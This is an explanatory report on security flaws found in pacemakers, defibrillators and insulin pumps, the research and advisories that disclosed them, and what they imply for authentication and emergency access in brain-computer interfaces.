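# Security lessons from hacked medical implants for brain-computer interfaces

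## Implants, brain interfaces and the security terms

The record of insecure medical implants is the best available evidence, though imperfect, about the security of devices that connect AI models to the brain. Since 2008, security researchers have publicly shown that pacemakers, defibrillators, insulin pumps and neurostimulators (implants that deliver electrical pulses to the brain, the spinal cord or a nerve) could take commands from unauthorized people. A brain-computer interface, or BCI, records brain activity and turns it into commands or text, and some BCIs also stimulate the brain. Few people have one, so BCIs have hardly any security record of their own. But an implanted BCI is built roughly like a pacemaker, with electronics inside the body, a communication link, and computers outside that can change what the electronics do.

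### The parts of a connected implant

The deep brain stimulator, a treatment for Parkinson's disease and other movement disorders, is a useful example because most of the other implants share its layout. *Brainjacking in deep brain stimulation and autonomy* (Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues, 2018) describes the hardware. A surgeon places electrodes in a precisely chosen part of the brain and runs wires from them under the skin to an implantable pulse generator, usually in the chest. The electrodes and wires together are called the leads. The pulse generator contains a battery, a microprocessor, memory and a radio antenna. Its firmware (the stored software that runs its basic functions) controls the pulses sent down the leads. Most pacemakers have the same arrangement, except that the leads end in the heart.

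The rest of the system sits outside the body. A programmer is the external device that clinicians use to read and change an implant's settings. Many heart patients also have a home monitor, a bedside unit or phone app that passes data from the implant to the clinic or the maker. Boston Scientific's (2026) instructions to clinics, for example, describe a bedside unit that forwards heart episodes recorded by the implant to the company's own monitoring system. In practice, then, the maker's servers are part of the device too. Some of these servers can also send data in the other direction, towards the patient. CyberScoop reported on two models of Medtronic programmer that took software updates over the company's network. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether medical devices may go on sale and monitors them afterwards, had confirmed that an intruder could exploit that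 network to change how the programmers worked.

In an ordinary change of settings, a woman with Parkinson's disease comes to the clinic because her tremor has returned. Her neurologist opens a radio session between the programmer and the pulse generator, reads the existing settings, and chooses a somewhat stronger pulse. The programmer transmits the new value, and the firmware stores it in memory for the generator to use from then on. The neurologist watches the tremor, adjusts the pulse again, and sets a range. At home, the patient can adjust the stimulation only within that range, using a simpler programmer.

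The generator in this story receives only a radio message. Whether the neurologist is the only person who can change the therapy depends on two checks. Authentication confirms the source of a message or the identity of a user, and authorisation determines what an authenticated user may do. The patient's limited range is an example of authorisation. An attacker also has several places to try, since a corrupted programmer could send a bad setting over an uncompromised radio link.

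### What the devices can do to the body

A pacemaker sends small pulses to a heart that beats too slowly. Some patients have almost no heart rhythm of their own, so for them a pacemaker that stops is an emergency within seconds. An implantable defibrillator monitors the heart for dangerously fast rhythms and ends them with a strong shock. It can harm the patient by withholding a needed shock or giving an unnecessary one.

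Most patients wear insulin pumps outside the body, with a thin tube under the skin, so the pumps are not strictly implants. This report includes them because they are small, wireless and life-sustaining, and because some of the most important findings concern them. Too much insulin can cause unconsciousness or death, and too little lets blood sugar rise to dangerous levels over hours.

Neurostimulators are more varied. Surgeons have implanted deep brain stimulators in tens of thousands of people, and the effects depend heavily on where the electrodes sit. Pugh and colleagues note that stimulation can relieve a movement disorder but can also alter a patient's motivational or emotional state. Spinal cord stimulators treat chronic pain. If one fails, the pain returns, and if one is set badly, it can produce unpleasant sensations. Responsive neurostimulators treat epilepsy by recording from the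 brain continuously and stimulating when the recording matches a pattern the clinician has specified. This is a closed loop, in which the device measures the body and adjusts its own output without a person deciding each change. Among devices now in ordinary clinical use, the responsive neurostimulator is probably the most similar to a BCI whose model output drives stimulation.

Tu (2026), reviewing the clinical safety evidence, distinguishes BCIs with electrodes that penetrate the cortex, lie on its surface, or sit inside a vein in the brain. In each case, a model called a decoder turns the recorded signals into an intended movement, word or state. A BCI that only records cannot deliver current to tissue, but it can still move a robotic arm the wrong way or produce a sentence that its user did not intend. Tu also counts the loss of functions on which participants may depend among the harms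 to track. Tu treats stimulation as an additional exposure. In security terms, stimulation gives the system write access, the ability to change neural activity. Tu also observes that implanted BCIs are starting to move from short laboratory sessions to long-term use at home, where no engineer is present to notice unusual behavior.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers usually classify the damage an intruder can do under three properties. One of these, confidentiality, means that only the right people can read the information. A deep brain stimulator may store its owner's name, diagnosis, settings and physician's details, according to Pugh and colleagues, so anyone who reads that memory without permission breaks confidentiality even if the therapy is unaffected. The maker's servers hold far more data. After intruders entered Medtronic's corporate network in April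 2026, the company warned patients that their names, Social Security numbers and health information might have been exposed, according to SC Media's *Medtronic warns patients of data exposure following April cyberattack* (2026). Medtronic said that the attack had not affected the function or safety of its devices.

Integrity means that data and commands stay as authorised people left them. An insulin pump loses integrity if it delivers a dose that no authorised person chose. In 2022 the FDA warned that this could happen with one family of Medtronic pumps, though an intruder would have had to be nearby while the patient was pairing the pump with its other components.

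Availability means that the device works when the patient needs it. A pacemaker with a flat battery is unavailable, even if its data is secure. One flaw can threaten more than one property. Fortune (2017) reported on a pacemaker vulnerability that could have let an outsider either drain the battery quickly (a loss of availability) or change how the device operated (a loss of integrity). The maker's servers can also become unavailable. During a cyberattack in August 2026, Boston Scientific's *Update on recent cybersecurity incident* listed no known effect on the function of its heart implants or on patients already being monitored remotely, but clinics had trouble activating monitoring for new patients. The American Hospital Association (AHA) later told its members that activations could resume.

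Office security tends to focus on confidentiality, but for an implant it is generally more important that the device keeps working and its settings stay correct. A stolen diagnosis is a serious wrong, but a pacemaker that stops or accepts settings from a stranger can kill the patient.

### Vulnerability, demonstration, incident, injury

People who say an implant "got hacked" may mean any of four different things, and much of the public argument comes from shifting between these meanings.

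A vulnerability is a weakness that could be used to break a security property, whether or not anyone has used it. In a laboratory demonstration, researchers exploit the weakness themselves, on equipment and under conditions they control. *Hacking a Biotronik cardiac pacemaker* (Laskov, 2026) summarises a recent demonstration in which Marie Moe, Shayan Alinejad and Kristian Karlsen found that a Biotronik pacemaker had no authentication or authorisation for changes to its settings or firmware, and carried out some attacks on it from close range. *Hacket pacemaker* (Jørgenrud, 2026) reported from Norway that students had managed to run their own code on a pacemaker, quite possibly as part of the same work. Such results show whether an attack is feasible under the test conditions, but not whether anyone would carry it out in a crowded street or would want to.

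A malicious incident is one in which somebody interferes without permission with a real system in use. There were many in 2026, but they struck companies. By early September at least ten medical technology firms had disclosed attacks, according to the Thai news outlet Posttoday (2026), which warns that an attack on a firm's office systems does not mean that anyone has hacked its devices. Digital Health Insights noted that nearly every disclosure said no products were affected, and judged this "true as far as it goes". That seems right. The companies were reporting on themselves, often within days and with investigations still open, but several supported the claim by saying that they kept their device networks separate from their business networks.

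Patient injury is separate from the compromise of a device, and can occur without it. The attack on Stryker, which makes surgical equipment, shut down ordering, shipping and manufacturing for weeks, MedTech Dive reported. Some patients waiting for custom-made products in the week of 16 March had their procedures postponed, although the company said no devices had been touched. Devices can also contain a flaw that criminals are exploiting elsewhere without any confirmed harm. In late 2021 criminals were exploiting a flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of logging software, across many industries. Medical devices contained the flaw too, but the FDA knew of no confirmed adverse events affecting them.

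Even careful writers blur the distinction between demonstrations and criminal attacks. Pugh and colleagues call an attack on a deep brain stimulator "currently hypothetical" and then cite "documented attacks" on insulin pumps and pacemakers as a reason to think it may not remain hypothetical. The well-known attacks on pumps and pacemakers were researchers' demonstrations. The inference may still hold, since a demonstration on one implant is some evidence about others, but a reader could easily conclude that criminals had already attacked heart patients.

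### What a severity score measures

News reports about vulnerabilities often quote a score out of ten. It normally comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) owns and maintains. The base score runs from 0 to 10 and covers the qualities of a flaw that stay constant over time and across users, according to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 User Guide*. The security company Sophos lists the two sets of questions that analysts answer in the newer version 4.0. One set covers how hard the flaw is to exploit: whether an attacker can work over a network or must be nearby or have physical access, how complex the attack is, what conditions and privileges it requires, and whether a user has to do something. The other rates the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability as high, low or none,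 both for the vulnerable system and for any systems beyond it. A formula turns the answers into the score. Neither set covers how many people want to attack the device or whether anyone has tried. FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) states that the base score "Measures Severity, not Risk". Analysts can add information about actual threats and about where the device is used, but if they leave those fields blank, the calculation assumes the highest severity for both, according to FIRST's specification. A pacemaker flaw that no criminal has looked at can therefore score as high as a web server flaw that criminals exploit every day.

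A second, less often noticed mismatch is that the base impact ratings measure effects on a system, not on a person. Total loss of availability is rated high for both an office printer and a pacemaker.

### Has anyone attacked a patient's implant?

No public source reviewed here confirms a malicious attack on a patient through an implant or an insulin pump. The FDA's *Cybersecurity* page lists 18 safety communications and alerts from June 2013 to January 2025, seven of which concern heart implants, their programmers or home monitors, or insulin pumps. For all 18, the FDA says it is not aware of any injuries or deaths associated with cybersecurity incidents, or of anyone purposely targeting specific devices in clinical use. None of the 18 mentions a neurostimulator or a BCI, which could mean that those devices are safer or only that fewer people have examined them.

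The FDA's phrase "not aware" is honest, but its value depends on how the agency would learn of an attack. Manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals have reporting duties, while doctors and patients report voluntarily. Someone also has to suspect an attack before anyone can report it. When a heart patient dies of an arrhythmia, or a diabetic is found unconscious with low blood sugar, the disease itself looks like the cause.

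Device logs often may not help at this point. Implants have little spare memory or power, and they keep records mainly for clinical purposes. If a device doesn't authenticate the sender of a command, as with the Biotronik pacemaker, even a complete log could show only that a setting changed and when, not who changed it.

A statistical rule of thumb is that if *n* patient-years pass without an observed event, the true yearly rate is probably below 3/*n*, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. That assumes every event gets noticed. If doctors and investigators recognise only a fraction *d* of attacks, the bound rises to 3/(*dn*). If they catch one attack in ten, the same record is compatible with ten times as many attacks, and as *d* approaches zero, the absence of observed attacks stops being informative. Nobody seems to have a good estimate of *d* for implants.

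Some kinds of attack would be easier to detect than others. Disabling hundreds of pacemakers in one city would cause a cluster of deaths that doctors and the manufacturer could hardly miss, and an extortionist has to make himself known to get paid. The absence of reports is therefore strong evidence that such attacks haven't happened. It is much weaker evidence about a single, quiet attack on one person by somebody who knew what device they had. A low rate of past attacks also doesn't guarantee a low rate in the future, because attackers choose their targets and may start choosing implants when the tools get cheaper.

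Finding no attacks is even weaker evidence of safety for BCIs, because they have so few users that even a fairly high attack rate could have produced no cases so far. Tu describes small and sometimes overlapping groups of participants, incomplete long-term surveillance, and limited data from removed devices.

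## Authentication and emergency access in pacemakers and defibrillators

Researchers have repeatedly found heart implants that carry out correctly formatted commands without checking who sent them, although engineers have known for decades how to make that check. The usual justification is that a doctor who has never met the patient may need to access the device urgently. That need justifies some openness, but much less than researchers have found.

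### What authentication checks

Authenticating a message gives the receiver good reason to believe that it came from someone who holds a particular secret and that nobody altered it on the way. A common method is the message authentication code, in which the programmer and the implant share a secret key *k*. For each command *m*, the programmer computes a short tag, *t* = MAC(*k*, *m*), and sends it with the command. The implant repeats the computation and ignores the command unless the tags match. Someone without *k* can only guess, and a guess at an *L*-bit tag succeeds about once in 2^*L* tries, or about once in 18 quintillion for a 64-bit tag.

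The tag alone would not stop somebody from recording a genuine command and resending it later. To prevent this, the implant can start each session by sending a new random number *n*, and the programmer computes the tag over *n* and *m* together. The implant rejects an old recording because its tag was computed with a different *n*.

Encryption hides a message's contents from eavesdroppers, but it does not necessarily show who sent the message or whether anyone changed it. In some widely used ciphers, the encrypted text *c* is just the message *m* combined bit by bit with a secret stream *s* (*c* = *m* ⊕ *s*). An attacker who flips a bit of *c* therefore flips the same bit of *m*, even without being able to read the message. An implant could also authenticate commands without encrypting them, which would prevent forgery but let anyone read them. If a pacemaker could have only one of the two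 protections, authentication would be the better choice.

A valid authentication tag on a command does not show that the programmer that sent it is authorised to issue it. The implant needs a separate rule for which programmers may, for example, switch off a therapy.

Some makers have instead relied on keeping the design secret, hoping that nobody would work out the format of the radio messages. Every unit of a model then shares the same secret, so anyone with one unit and enough patience can learn it, and the maker cannot easily change it afterwards. Cryptographers have followed the opposite rule since Auguste Kerckhoffs stated it in 1883: a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public.

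### The 2008 defibrillator study

In *Pacemakers and Implantable Cardiac Defibrillators* (2008), Daniel Halperin and eight colleagues, including a cardiologist, examined what three kinds of attacker could do to one defibrillator, a Medtronic model introduced in 2003. The first attacker had obtained a clinic's programmer, the second could only listen to the radio traffic, and the third could also transmit.

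The programmer did not check whether its user was a clinician, so anyone who had one could use it. The implant sent data unencrypted, so the team could learn the patient's name, date of birth and diagnosis and pick up heart signals by listening to its transmissions. By transmitting to the implant, they changed the stored patient name and the clock, turned off therapies, and triggered the test shock that clinicians use to provoke a dangerous rhythm under controlled conditions. They also found that they could keep the implant's radio active, which would shorten its battery life.

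The team tested the defibrillator on a laboratory bench from a few centimetres away and did not try to extend the range. An attacker that close to a patient has simpler ways to do harm, and the team thought the risk to patients was low. But the study showed that the need to be close was almost the only thing protecting the device, and makers were already moving to radios with a longer range.

Halperin's group also proposed three defences that take no energy from the implant's battery. Each uses a small extra circuit powered by the radio signal of whoever is requesting access. In the first, the circuit sounds a buzzer to tell the patient that somebody is communicating with the implant. In the second, it runs the challenge and response described above and wakes the main device only if the answer is correct. In the third, it sends a temporary key as sound through the patient's body to a microphone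 held against the skin. The team built a prototype and tested it under bacon and ground beef, a stand-in for human tissue. But in 2010 Tzipora Halevi and Nitesh Saxena reported that a microphone up to about a metre away could recover such a key.

### Longer range, and a first attempt at hiding the data

By 2016, clinicians could communicate with many defibrillators from across the room. In *On the (in)security of the Latest Generation Implantable Cardiac Defibrillators*, Eduard Marin and five colleagues studied a recent, widely used model whose radio worked at two to five metres. They used cheap equipment and reconstructed the whole message format by observing the devices without opening them.

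The researchers found that the manufacturer had scrambled the data sent over the air, which earlier studies had not found. This protection relied on keeping the design secret, which Kerckhoffs had warned against, and it failed once the researchers worked out the scrambling. They could then read patient data and carry out attacks on availability, and they gave evidence that attacks on the therapy itself were possible. They judged that the findings applied to at least ten types of defibrillator then on sale. Some of the group later examined a neurostimulator.

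In 2008 the attacker had to stand within touching distance of the patient. From five metres, an attacker could reach a patient across a waiting room or in a railway carriage, where a stranger with a bag would not stand out. However, this range was shown only in a laboratory. A crowded place adds interference, and the attack works only while the implant's radio is on.

### The Conexus advisory

*Medtronic Conexus Radio Frequency Telemetry Protocol (Update C)* (2019) is an advisory from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) about Conexus, the radio system that links many Medtronic defibrillators to their programmers and home monitors. It credits seven researchers, six of whom wrote the 2016 paper. The advisory lists 19 families of implants but does not give the number of patients. The Minneapolis *Star Tribune* reported that up to 750,000 devices were affected.

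CISA scored Conexus's lack of authentication and its lack of encryption as separate flaws. Without authentication or authorisation, someone nearby could change an implant's memory. This flaw scored 9.3 out of 10, with high ratings for loss of integrity and availability and none for confidentiality. The lack of encryption, which let someone nearby listen to transmissions, scored 6.5, with a high rating for loss of confidentiality and none for integrity or availability. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Medtronic security advisory* (2019), issued a day after the American one, warned that an attacker might also change the settings of a home monitor or a clinic's programmer.

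An attacker needed suitable radio equipment, had to be close to the patient, and had to catch the implant while its radio was on. In the clinic, a session could begin only through a separate, very short-range link, which required someone to come near the patient's chest. Outside the clinic, the implant briefly switched its radio on to send scheduled reports and alerts. These unattended transmissions are a weak point in any defence based on closeness, because the home monitor was useful precisely because it didn't require anyone to come near the patient's chest.

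The brief windows when the radio is active hardly affect the score, because CISA's analysts rated the complexity of the attack as low. They could arguably have treated the wait for an active radio as a condition outside the attacker's control. The same formula would then give 8.0 and lower the flaw from "critical" to "high", though the missing check would be just as serious a design fault.

Fixes came slowly. When the advisory first appeared, on 21 March 2019, Medtronic had added controls to detect and respond to misuse of Conexus, and CyberScoop reported that further measures were still in development. Patches for the implants themselves followed model by model, and patients received them at ordinary clinic visits. The advisory's third update, dated 8 April 2021, more than two years after the first warning, added the Protecta family to the patched models. It still listed no patch for eight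 families, including Concerto, Secura and Virtuoso, and three others had one only in the United States. In the meantime, Medtronic in effect asked patients and clinics to make up for the missing protection. Its advice, which CISA passed on, was to use home monitors only in private places and to keep physical control of monitors and programmers.

### A pacemaker from a researcher's own chest

Marie Moe, a Norwegian security researcher who depends on a pacemaker, began studying products from its German manufacturer, Biotronik, in 2015. The project produced four master's theses in its first five years, according to *Security testing of the pacemaker ecosystem* (2020), from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF. The researchers withheld their latest results for a year to give Biotronik time to respond.

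Those results partly reassured Moe. In *Uncovering vulnerabilities in pacemakers*, published by mnemonic, the security company where she then worked, she wrote that the monitoring system could not send commands to the implant remotely and that her own pacemaker was "not at immediate risk from hackers". As a cryptographer, she was less happy that the system encrypted patient data with keys an outsider could recover and that some of its protocols still used DES, a cipher from the 1970s. She also said that Biotronik had taken the reports seriously.

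The newest study, a master's thesis project carried out with Moe, examined the pacemaker itself. Shayan Alinejad and Kristian Karlsen of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology analysed the software of a device that, according to Jørgenrud, surgeons had earlier implanted in Moe. They bypassed the limits in the manufacturer's programs and took control of the firmware. Their thesis had not yet been graded in October 2026. According to Laskov, the models were the Evia DR-T pacemaker and the ICS 3000 programmer, and the students and Moe described their work in a talk titled *Hacking Hearts by Reverse Engineering Pacemaker Firmware*.

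The finding doesn't contradict Moe's earlier relief, because she was writing about attacks over a network, and the 2026 attacks worked from close by on a pacemaker no longer in anyone's body. The equipment was also old. In a 2019 statement about an earlier thesis, Biotronik said that it had distributed the ICS 3000 programmer between 2001 and 2012, and noted that the thesis was based on the programmer's software. Biotronik made that statement before the work on the pacemaker's firmware, so it doesn't address that work.

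The 2026 result comes from older models, so it is not a test of pacemakers on sale today, which may be much better protected. But people keep pacemakers for ten years or more, so some patients may still depend on design decisions made around 2010.

### The argument for open access

There is a serious reason for leaving implants open, and it deserves to be set out properly.

1. A patient with an implant may arrive unconscious, and so be unable to give a password or hand over a key.
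2. The clinician on duty may have no earlier connection with the patient, the patient's clinic or the device.
3. That clinician may need to read or change the device's settings quickly to prevent serious harm.
4. Strict authentication may keep that clinician out.
5. Therefore the device must accept commands from anyone.

The first two premises are plainly true. People with heart implants collapse more often than most, and they travel.

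A rough calculation shows why doctors care about emergency access. Suppose that once in every 100,000 patient-years (an invented rate), strict authentication locked out a clinician who needed access. Across 750,000 implants, that would affect seven or eight patients a year. No attacks on patients have been confirmed. On the record so far, then, an authentication scheme that fails even rarely could do more harm than the attackers it keeps out. Security researchers who call for strict authentication therefore share the burden of proof, which they sometimes place entirely on its critics.

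The conclusion does not follow from premises 1 to 4. They show that the device must admit a clinician it has no record of, but not that it must admit everybody within five metres or let them perform every operation. No emergency doctor needs to replace a pacemaker's firmware, for instance. Even if the argument justifies unauthenticated changes to pacing, it does not justify the lack of authentication that Moe, Alinejad and Karlsen found for firmware updates.

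### An ambulance crew abroad

Suppose a woman from Oslo with an implanted defibrillator collapses at a railway station in Lisbon. She cannot speak, and the ambulance crew has never heard of her clinic. In the first half hour, the crew would normally not try to use the implant's radio, because each maker's programmers generally work only with its own devices and hospitals keep them in cardiology departments. The crew would instead treat her with drugs and an external defibrillator, which can also pace the heart through the skin.

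If a defibrillator is giving a patient shocks she doesn't need, an emergency crew can hold a magnet against her chest. Most defibrillators respond by suspending their shocks, and most pacemakers respond by pacing at a fixed rate. The details vary by model, and on some devices the clinic can turn the response off. The magnet provides emergency access without authentication, and doctors have relied on it for decades. Someone has to hold it against the patient's body, it can trigger very few responses, and its effect usually ends when it is removed.

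The fourth premise begins to matter at the hospital. The staff find an implant card in the patient's wallet, or recognise the maker from an X-ray, and a cardiologist fetches the right programmer. The cardiologist wants to see which rhythms the device recorded before the collapse, and perhaps to change how it responds to them. Neither is possible if the only key is in Oslo and it is three in the morning, but authentication causes no delay if every programmer of that brand holds a working key. The premise is therefore true of some authentication schemes and false of others, and choosing between them involves both engineering and hospital operations.

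### Four ways to let a stranger in

The oldest way to allow emergency access is to require touch or closeness. A link that works only against the skin gives an unknown clinician full access but keeps out someone across the room. The implant can also measure distance. In 2009 Kasper Rasmussen and colleagues proposed that it send a radio challenge and accept only an ultrasound reply. Radio takes almost no time to cross a room, so if the reply arrives after a delay *τ*, its sender can be no further away than *vτ*, where *v* is the speed of sound. A reply sent through air from a metre away takes at least about three milliseconds, however powerful the attacker's equipment. Designers have to make sure that the sensor responds only to real sound, which is more difficult than it seems.

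Other proposals grant access to anyone who can measure the patient's heartbeat by touch, and the implant checks that measurement against its own. But cameras can now estimate a pulse from slight changes in skin colour, so an attacker may not need to touch the patient. Every scheme of this kind also admits anyone who really is close, such as a fellow passenger on a packed train, an abusive partner or a thief whose victim is asleep.

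*Absence Makes the Heart Grow Fonder* (Tamara Denning, Kevin Fu and Tadayoshi Kohno, 2008) suggested pairing the implant with a guardian, a separate device that the patient wears, such as a bracelet. The implant would refuse access to strangers while the guardian is present and allow it when the guardian is removed. An emergency crew could then get access by taking the guardian off, but so could an attacker, and the implant would stay open whenever the patient forgot to wear it. Keeping the implant closed when the guardian is absent would protect a forgetful patient, but the crew could no longer get access by removing the guardian.

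In 2011, Shyamnath Gollakota and colleagues described a variant that needs no change to the implant. Their guardian, which they tested with commercial implants, jams unauthorised messages and relays permitted ones. It could protect people who already have insecure devices, which the other schemes in this group cannot do without surgery or new firmware. However, a strong enough transmitter can overpower the jamming, though the design sounds an alarm when this happens, and the patient has to wear the guardian and keep it charged. When Denning and colleagues interviewed 13 heart patients about mock-ups of several schemes, some disliked having to wear a visible reminder of their illness.

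An audible alert, like the buzzer in Halperin's prototype, does not restrict access, so its main advantage is that it never blocks a doctor. It only helps patients who are awake, can hear and understand it, and are able to move away, so it does not protect an unconscious patient. It also sounds during every legitimate session, so patients may learn to ignore it. An alert works best in addition to another safeguard, and it would at least help patients notice attacks that would otherwise go undetected.

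Emergency credentials have to be kept somewhere medical staff can reach them. A key printed on a bracelet works anywhere, but patients lose bracelets and strangers can photograph them. In 2010, Stuart Schechter suggested tattooing the key on the patient in ink visible only under ultraviolet light. Patients can't lose a tattoo, but a tattooed key is awkward to replace. Halperin's group gave each implant its own key, calculated from the implant's identity and a master key stored in the programmers: *K* = *f*(*K*_master, identity). Any hospital with the right programmer could then treat any patient, but a thief who extracted the master key from one programmer could calculate the key of every implant.

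If the maker's servers issued credentials on request, the company could cut off a stolen programmer within minutes, but the servers would have to be running whenever a doctor needed access. During Boston Scientific's outage in August 2026, patients with new heart devices had to transfer their data in person, according to Computerworld's *Hackere påvirker pacemakere og stjæler kræftpatienters journaler* (2026). The company had no timetable for a repair at that point. If its programmers had needed new permission for each session, the same outage could have prevented doctors from accessing implants.

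A credential that expires after a fixed time is a compromise between keeping access during server outages and limiting the use of stolen programmers. If a programmer renews its permission whenever it is online and each permission lasts 30 days, a week-long server outage locks out hardly anyone, and a stolen programmer stops working within a month. With a longer period, programmers can keep working through longer outages, but thieves can also use stolen ones for longer.

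The most defensible arrangement for a heart implant seems to be requiring both proximity and a valid credential for ordinary sessions. If the credential fails, physical contact alone would still let a clinician read the device and select from a few safe emergency modes, with an audible alert and a log entry. Contact alone would never give access to the firmware. An attacker at the patient's side would still have some power over the device, but not much more than a magnet already gives.

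### What security costs the battery

Makers also leave out protection to save energy. When the battery runs down, a surgeon must replace the pulse generator, and each operation carries a risk of infection. Elektroniknet's *Biotronik*, a July 2026 interview with the company's head of chip development, takes its headline from the remark that they count every electron.

Cryptographic computation uses very little of a pacemaker's energy. A pacemaker battery holds roughly one ampere-hour at 2.8 volts, or about 10,000 joules. Processing one 16-byte block with a modern cipher on a small low-power processor takes about 10 microjoules. An implant that did this 1,000 times a day for ten years would use about 37 joules, less than half a percent of the battery. These are order-of-magnitude estimates, but the conclusion would change only if they were off by a factor of ten or more.

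A complete authentication protocol uses more energy than its cipher alone, because the radio has to send extra messages and the processor has to stay awake for them. One published design, which includes protection against battery-draining attacks, increased the implant's total energy use by less than 7%. A 7% increase would shorten the life of a ten-year battery by about eight months. Some patients would need one more operation in their lifetime as a result, but the loss of battery life is not large enough to rule out authentication.

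False requests are the harder problem because an implant that checks every message also spends energy on the bad ones, so an attacker who keeps sending them can drain the battery without ever passing the check. Authentication alone does not prevent this and can make it slightly worse. Halperin's harvested power is a good solution because the requester's device supplies the energy for the check. Requiring contact before the main radio switches on is simpler and gives much the same protection, but it does not help with scheduled transmissions at home.

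### A BCI that does not keep its user alive

A woman with paralysis who uses an implanted BCI to speak through a computer may be unable to give a password more often than a heart patient. Even when she is fully awake, she may be able to give one only through the BCI, which is no help if the BCI has failed. She could also need emergency care at a hospital that doesn't have the key to her implant, but at present requiring a key would make little practical difference. Implanted BCIs have so few users that almost no hospital outside her trial would have the equipment to communicate with the implant.

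Emergency doctors mostly don't need to change a BCI's settings. A doctor treating a BCI user for pneumonia or a head injury has no urgent reason to adjust the decoder. The doctor may need to identify the device, for example before a brain scan, and to stop any stimulation that could be causing a seizure or interfering with surgery. The implant could allow both on contact, without a credential. Letting strangers switch off a pacemaker would be unsafe because some patients would die without it. A BCI that doesn't keep its user alive can safely offer an "off" command, which makes emergency access a much easier problem to solve.

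Switching off a brain-computer interface can still cause harm. A woman who speaks through her implant may lose her voice in an emergency, when she most needs to say what hurts. It would make sense to let physical contact stop the stimulation but leave recording and speech running, and to let her or a carer restart whatever was stopped without a trip to the clinic. If an implant both decodes movement and suppresses epileptic seizures, stopping it could bring the seizures back, so the designers would need to provide a safe reduced therapy instead of a simple off switch.

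The argument about battery life applies only partly to BCIs. Some implanted BCIs recharge through the skin and others draw power from outside the body, so using a few percent more power means more frequent charging rather than earlier surgery. But a BCI sends far more data than a pacemaker, all day long, and its electronics must not warm the surrounding tissue, so protecting the whole stream might use a noticeable share of the power budget. Commands that change stimulation or replace the firmware are a tiny part of that traffic, and authenticating them would use almost no power.

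## Authorised use and insulin pumps

People with insulin pumps give them instructions several times a day, whereas people with pacemakers do not program theirs, so it is much less obvious who should control a pump. Authorisation works like a table with a row for each user, a column for each operation, and a yes or no in every cell. A pump can check the table easily, but people disagree about who should fill it in.

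Four parties have a claim to decide what counts as authorised use of an insulin pump. Patients bear the consequences of how the pump is used, and many have worked out far more insulin doses than their doctors have. Clinicians prescribe the pump and help choose its settings. The maker decides which other devices and software can communicate with it. A regulator such as the FDA decides whether the maker may sell the pump, but has much less influence over what a patient does with it at home.

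Several popular insulin pumps could not distinguish between senders, so a stranger within radio range could send them some of the same commands as the patient.

### The disclosures of 2011 to 2016

In *Hijacking an insulin pump*, Li, Raghunathan and Jha (2011) described laboratory attacks on a popular system that monitors glucose and delivers insulin. They could listen to its radio traffic, impersonate one of its parts and alter the therapy. They proposed two defences, which Venere explained for lay readers in *New firewall to safeguard against medical-device hacking*. One used a cryptographic technique found in car keys and garage-door openers, in which the code changes with each use. The other sent signals along the patient's skin instead of through the air.

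In August 2011 Jay Radcliffe, a security researcher with type 1 diabetes, gave a public talk about weaknesses in his insulin pump. He later identified the maker as Medtronic and named the Paradigm 512, 522, 712 and 722 models. According to eWeek, the pump carried out commands from any source because it could not recognise a trusted one. Radcliffe advised owners to keep using their pumps and to press the company for answers. In the Associated Press' *Insulin pump maker identified after hacking talk* (2011), a Medtronic spokeswoman called the risk of deliberate manipulation "extremely low" and said the company knew of no attacks outside research. Tadayoshi Kohno, who had worked on the security of heart implants, agreed that the threat had not yet appeared but told the Associated Press (2011) that researchers were trying to judge what the risk might become.

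Two months later Barnaby Jack, then at the security company McAfee, took control of a pump at a conference in Miami. He said he could do it from up to 300 feet away, according to The Washington Times (2011). He kept his software and the details of the flaw private. Medtronic confirmed that it had made the pump.

Other pumps had similar weaknesses. Marín Fàbregas, Singelée and colleagues (2016) found no standard cryptography in a widely used pump. An outsider could read health data, replay old messages and insert new ones. The team built a protected version of the pump's wireless link on a small processor and measured its energy use. Limited energy is a weaker reason to omit cryptography from pumps than from heart implants, because replacing or recharging a pump's battery takes no surgery.

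In October 2016, Radcliffe published new findings on the Animas OneTouch Ping, a pump whose glucose meter doubles as a remote control. *R7-2016-07* (2016), published by Rapid7, the security company where he then worked, describes three weaknesses: the link was unencrypted, the pairing of meter and pump was weak, and nothing stopped an attacker from replaying old messages. Someone nearby could trigger a dose, although the patient could cancel it on the pump. Rapid7 believed attacks might work from a kilometre or more away, but presented this as an estimate rather than a test result.

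Animas, a division of Johnson & Johnson, responded faster than most makers in this history. It received the details on 21 April, supplied protective measures on 21 September, and wrote to patients. In a public statement quoted by SC Magazine, it called the probability of unauthorised access "extremely low". Patients could remove the risk by switching off the pump's radio, but then they could no longer use the remote control. Radcliffe said he would still put his own children on the pump if their doctors recommended it. He compared taking someone off a pump over this risk to never flying because a plane might crash.

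### The MiniMed warnings

Two separate recalls involved Medtronic's older insulin pumps. The first concerned an optional remote controller that let users give themselves a dose without touching the pump. In August, Medtronic (2018) warned that someone nearby could record the remote's signal during a dose and replay it later. The attack worked only if the user had turned on features that were off by default and ignored the pump's alerts. CISA's *Medtronic MiniMed MMT-500 and MMT-503 Remote Controllers* (2018) rated the flaw's severity at 5.3 out of 10.

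Medtronic first told customers how to disable the feature when they were not using it. But it acknowledged in its *Urgent Medical Device Recall* that it had notified only those whose pumps were under warranty. Customers with expired warranties were at no less risk, and they probably had the oldest equipment. In October 2021, more than three years after the first warning, the company extended the notice to everyone it believed might still have a remote and asked them to stop using it and return it.

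The second recall concerned the pumps themselves. *Certain Medtronic MiniMed Insulin Pumps Have Potential Cybersecurity Risks* (FDA, 27 June 2019) warned that an unauthorised person could connect to a nearby pump and make it deliver too much insulin or stop delivery. The recall covered the MiniMed 508 and most of the Paradigm series, including a few models available only outside the United States. HIPAA Journal traced the flaw to missing authentication or authorisation and reported a severity score of 7.1. The American Hospital Association (2019) reported that about 4,000 US patients were affected. Neither the FDA nor Medtronic knew of anyone who had been harmed.

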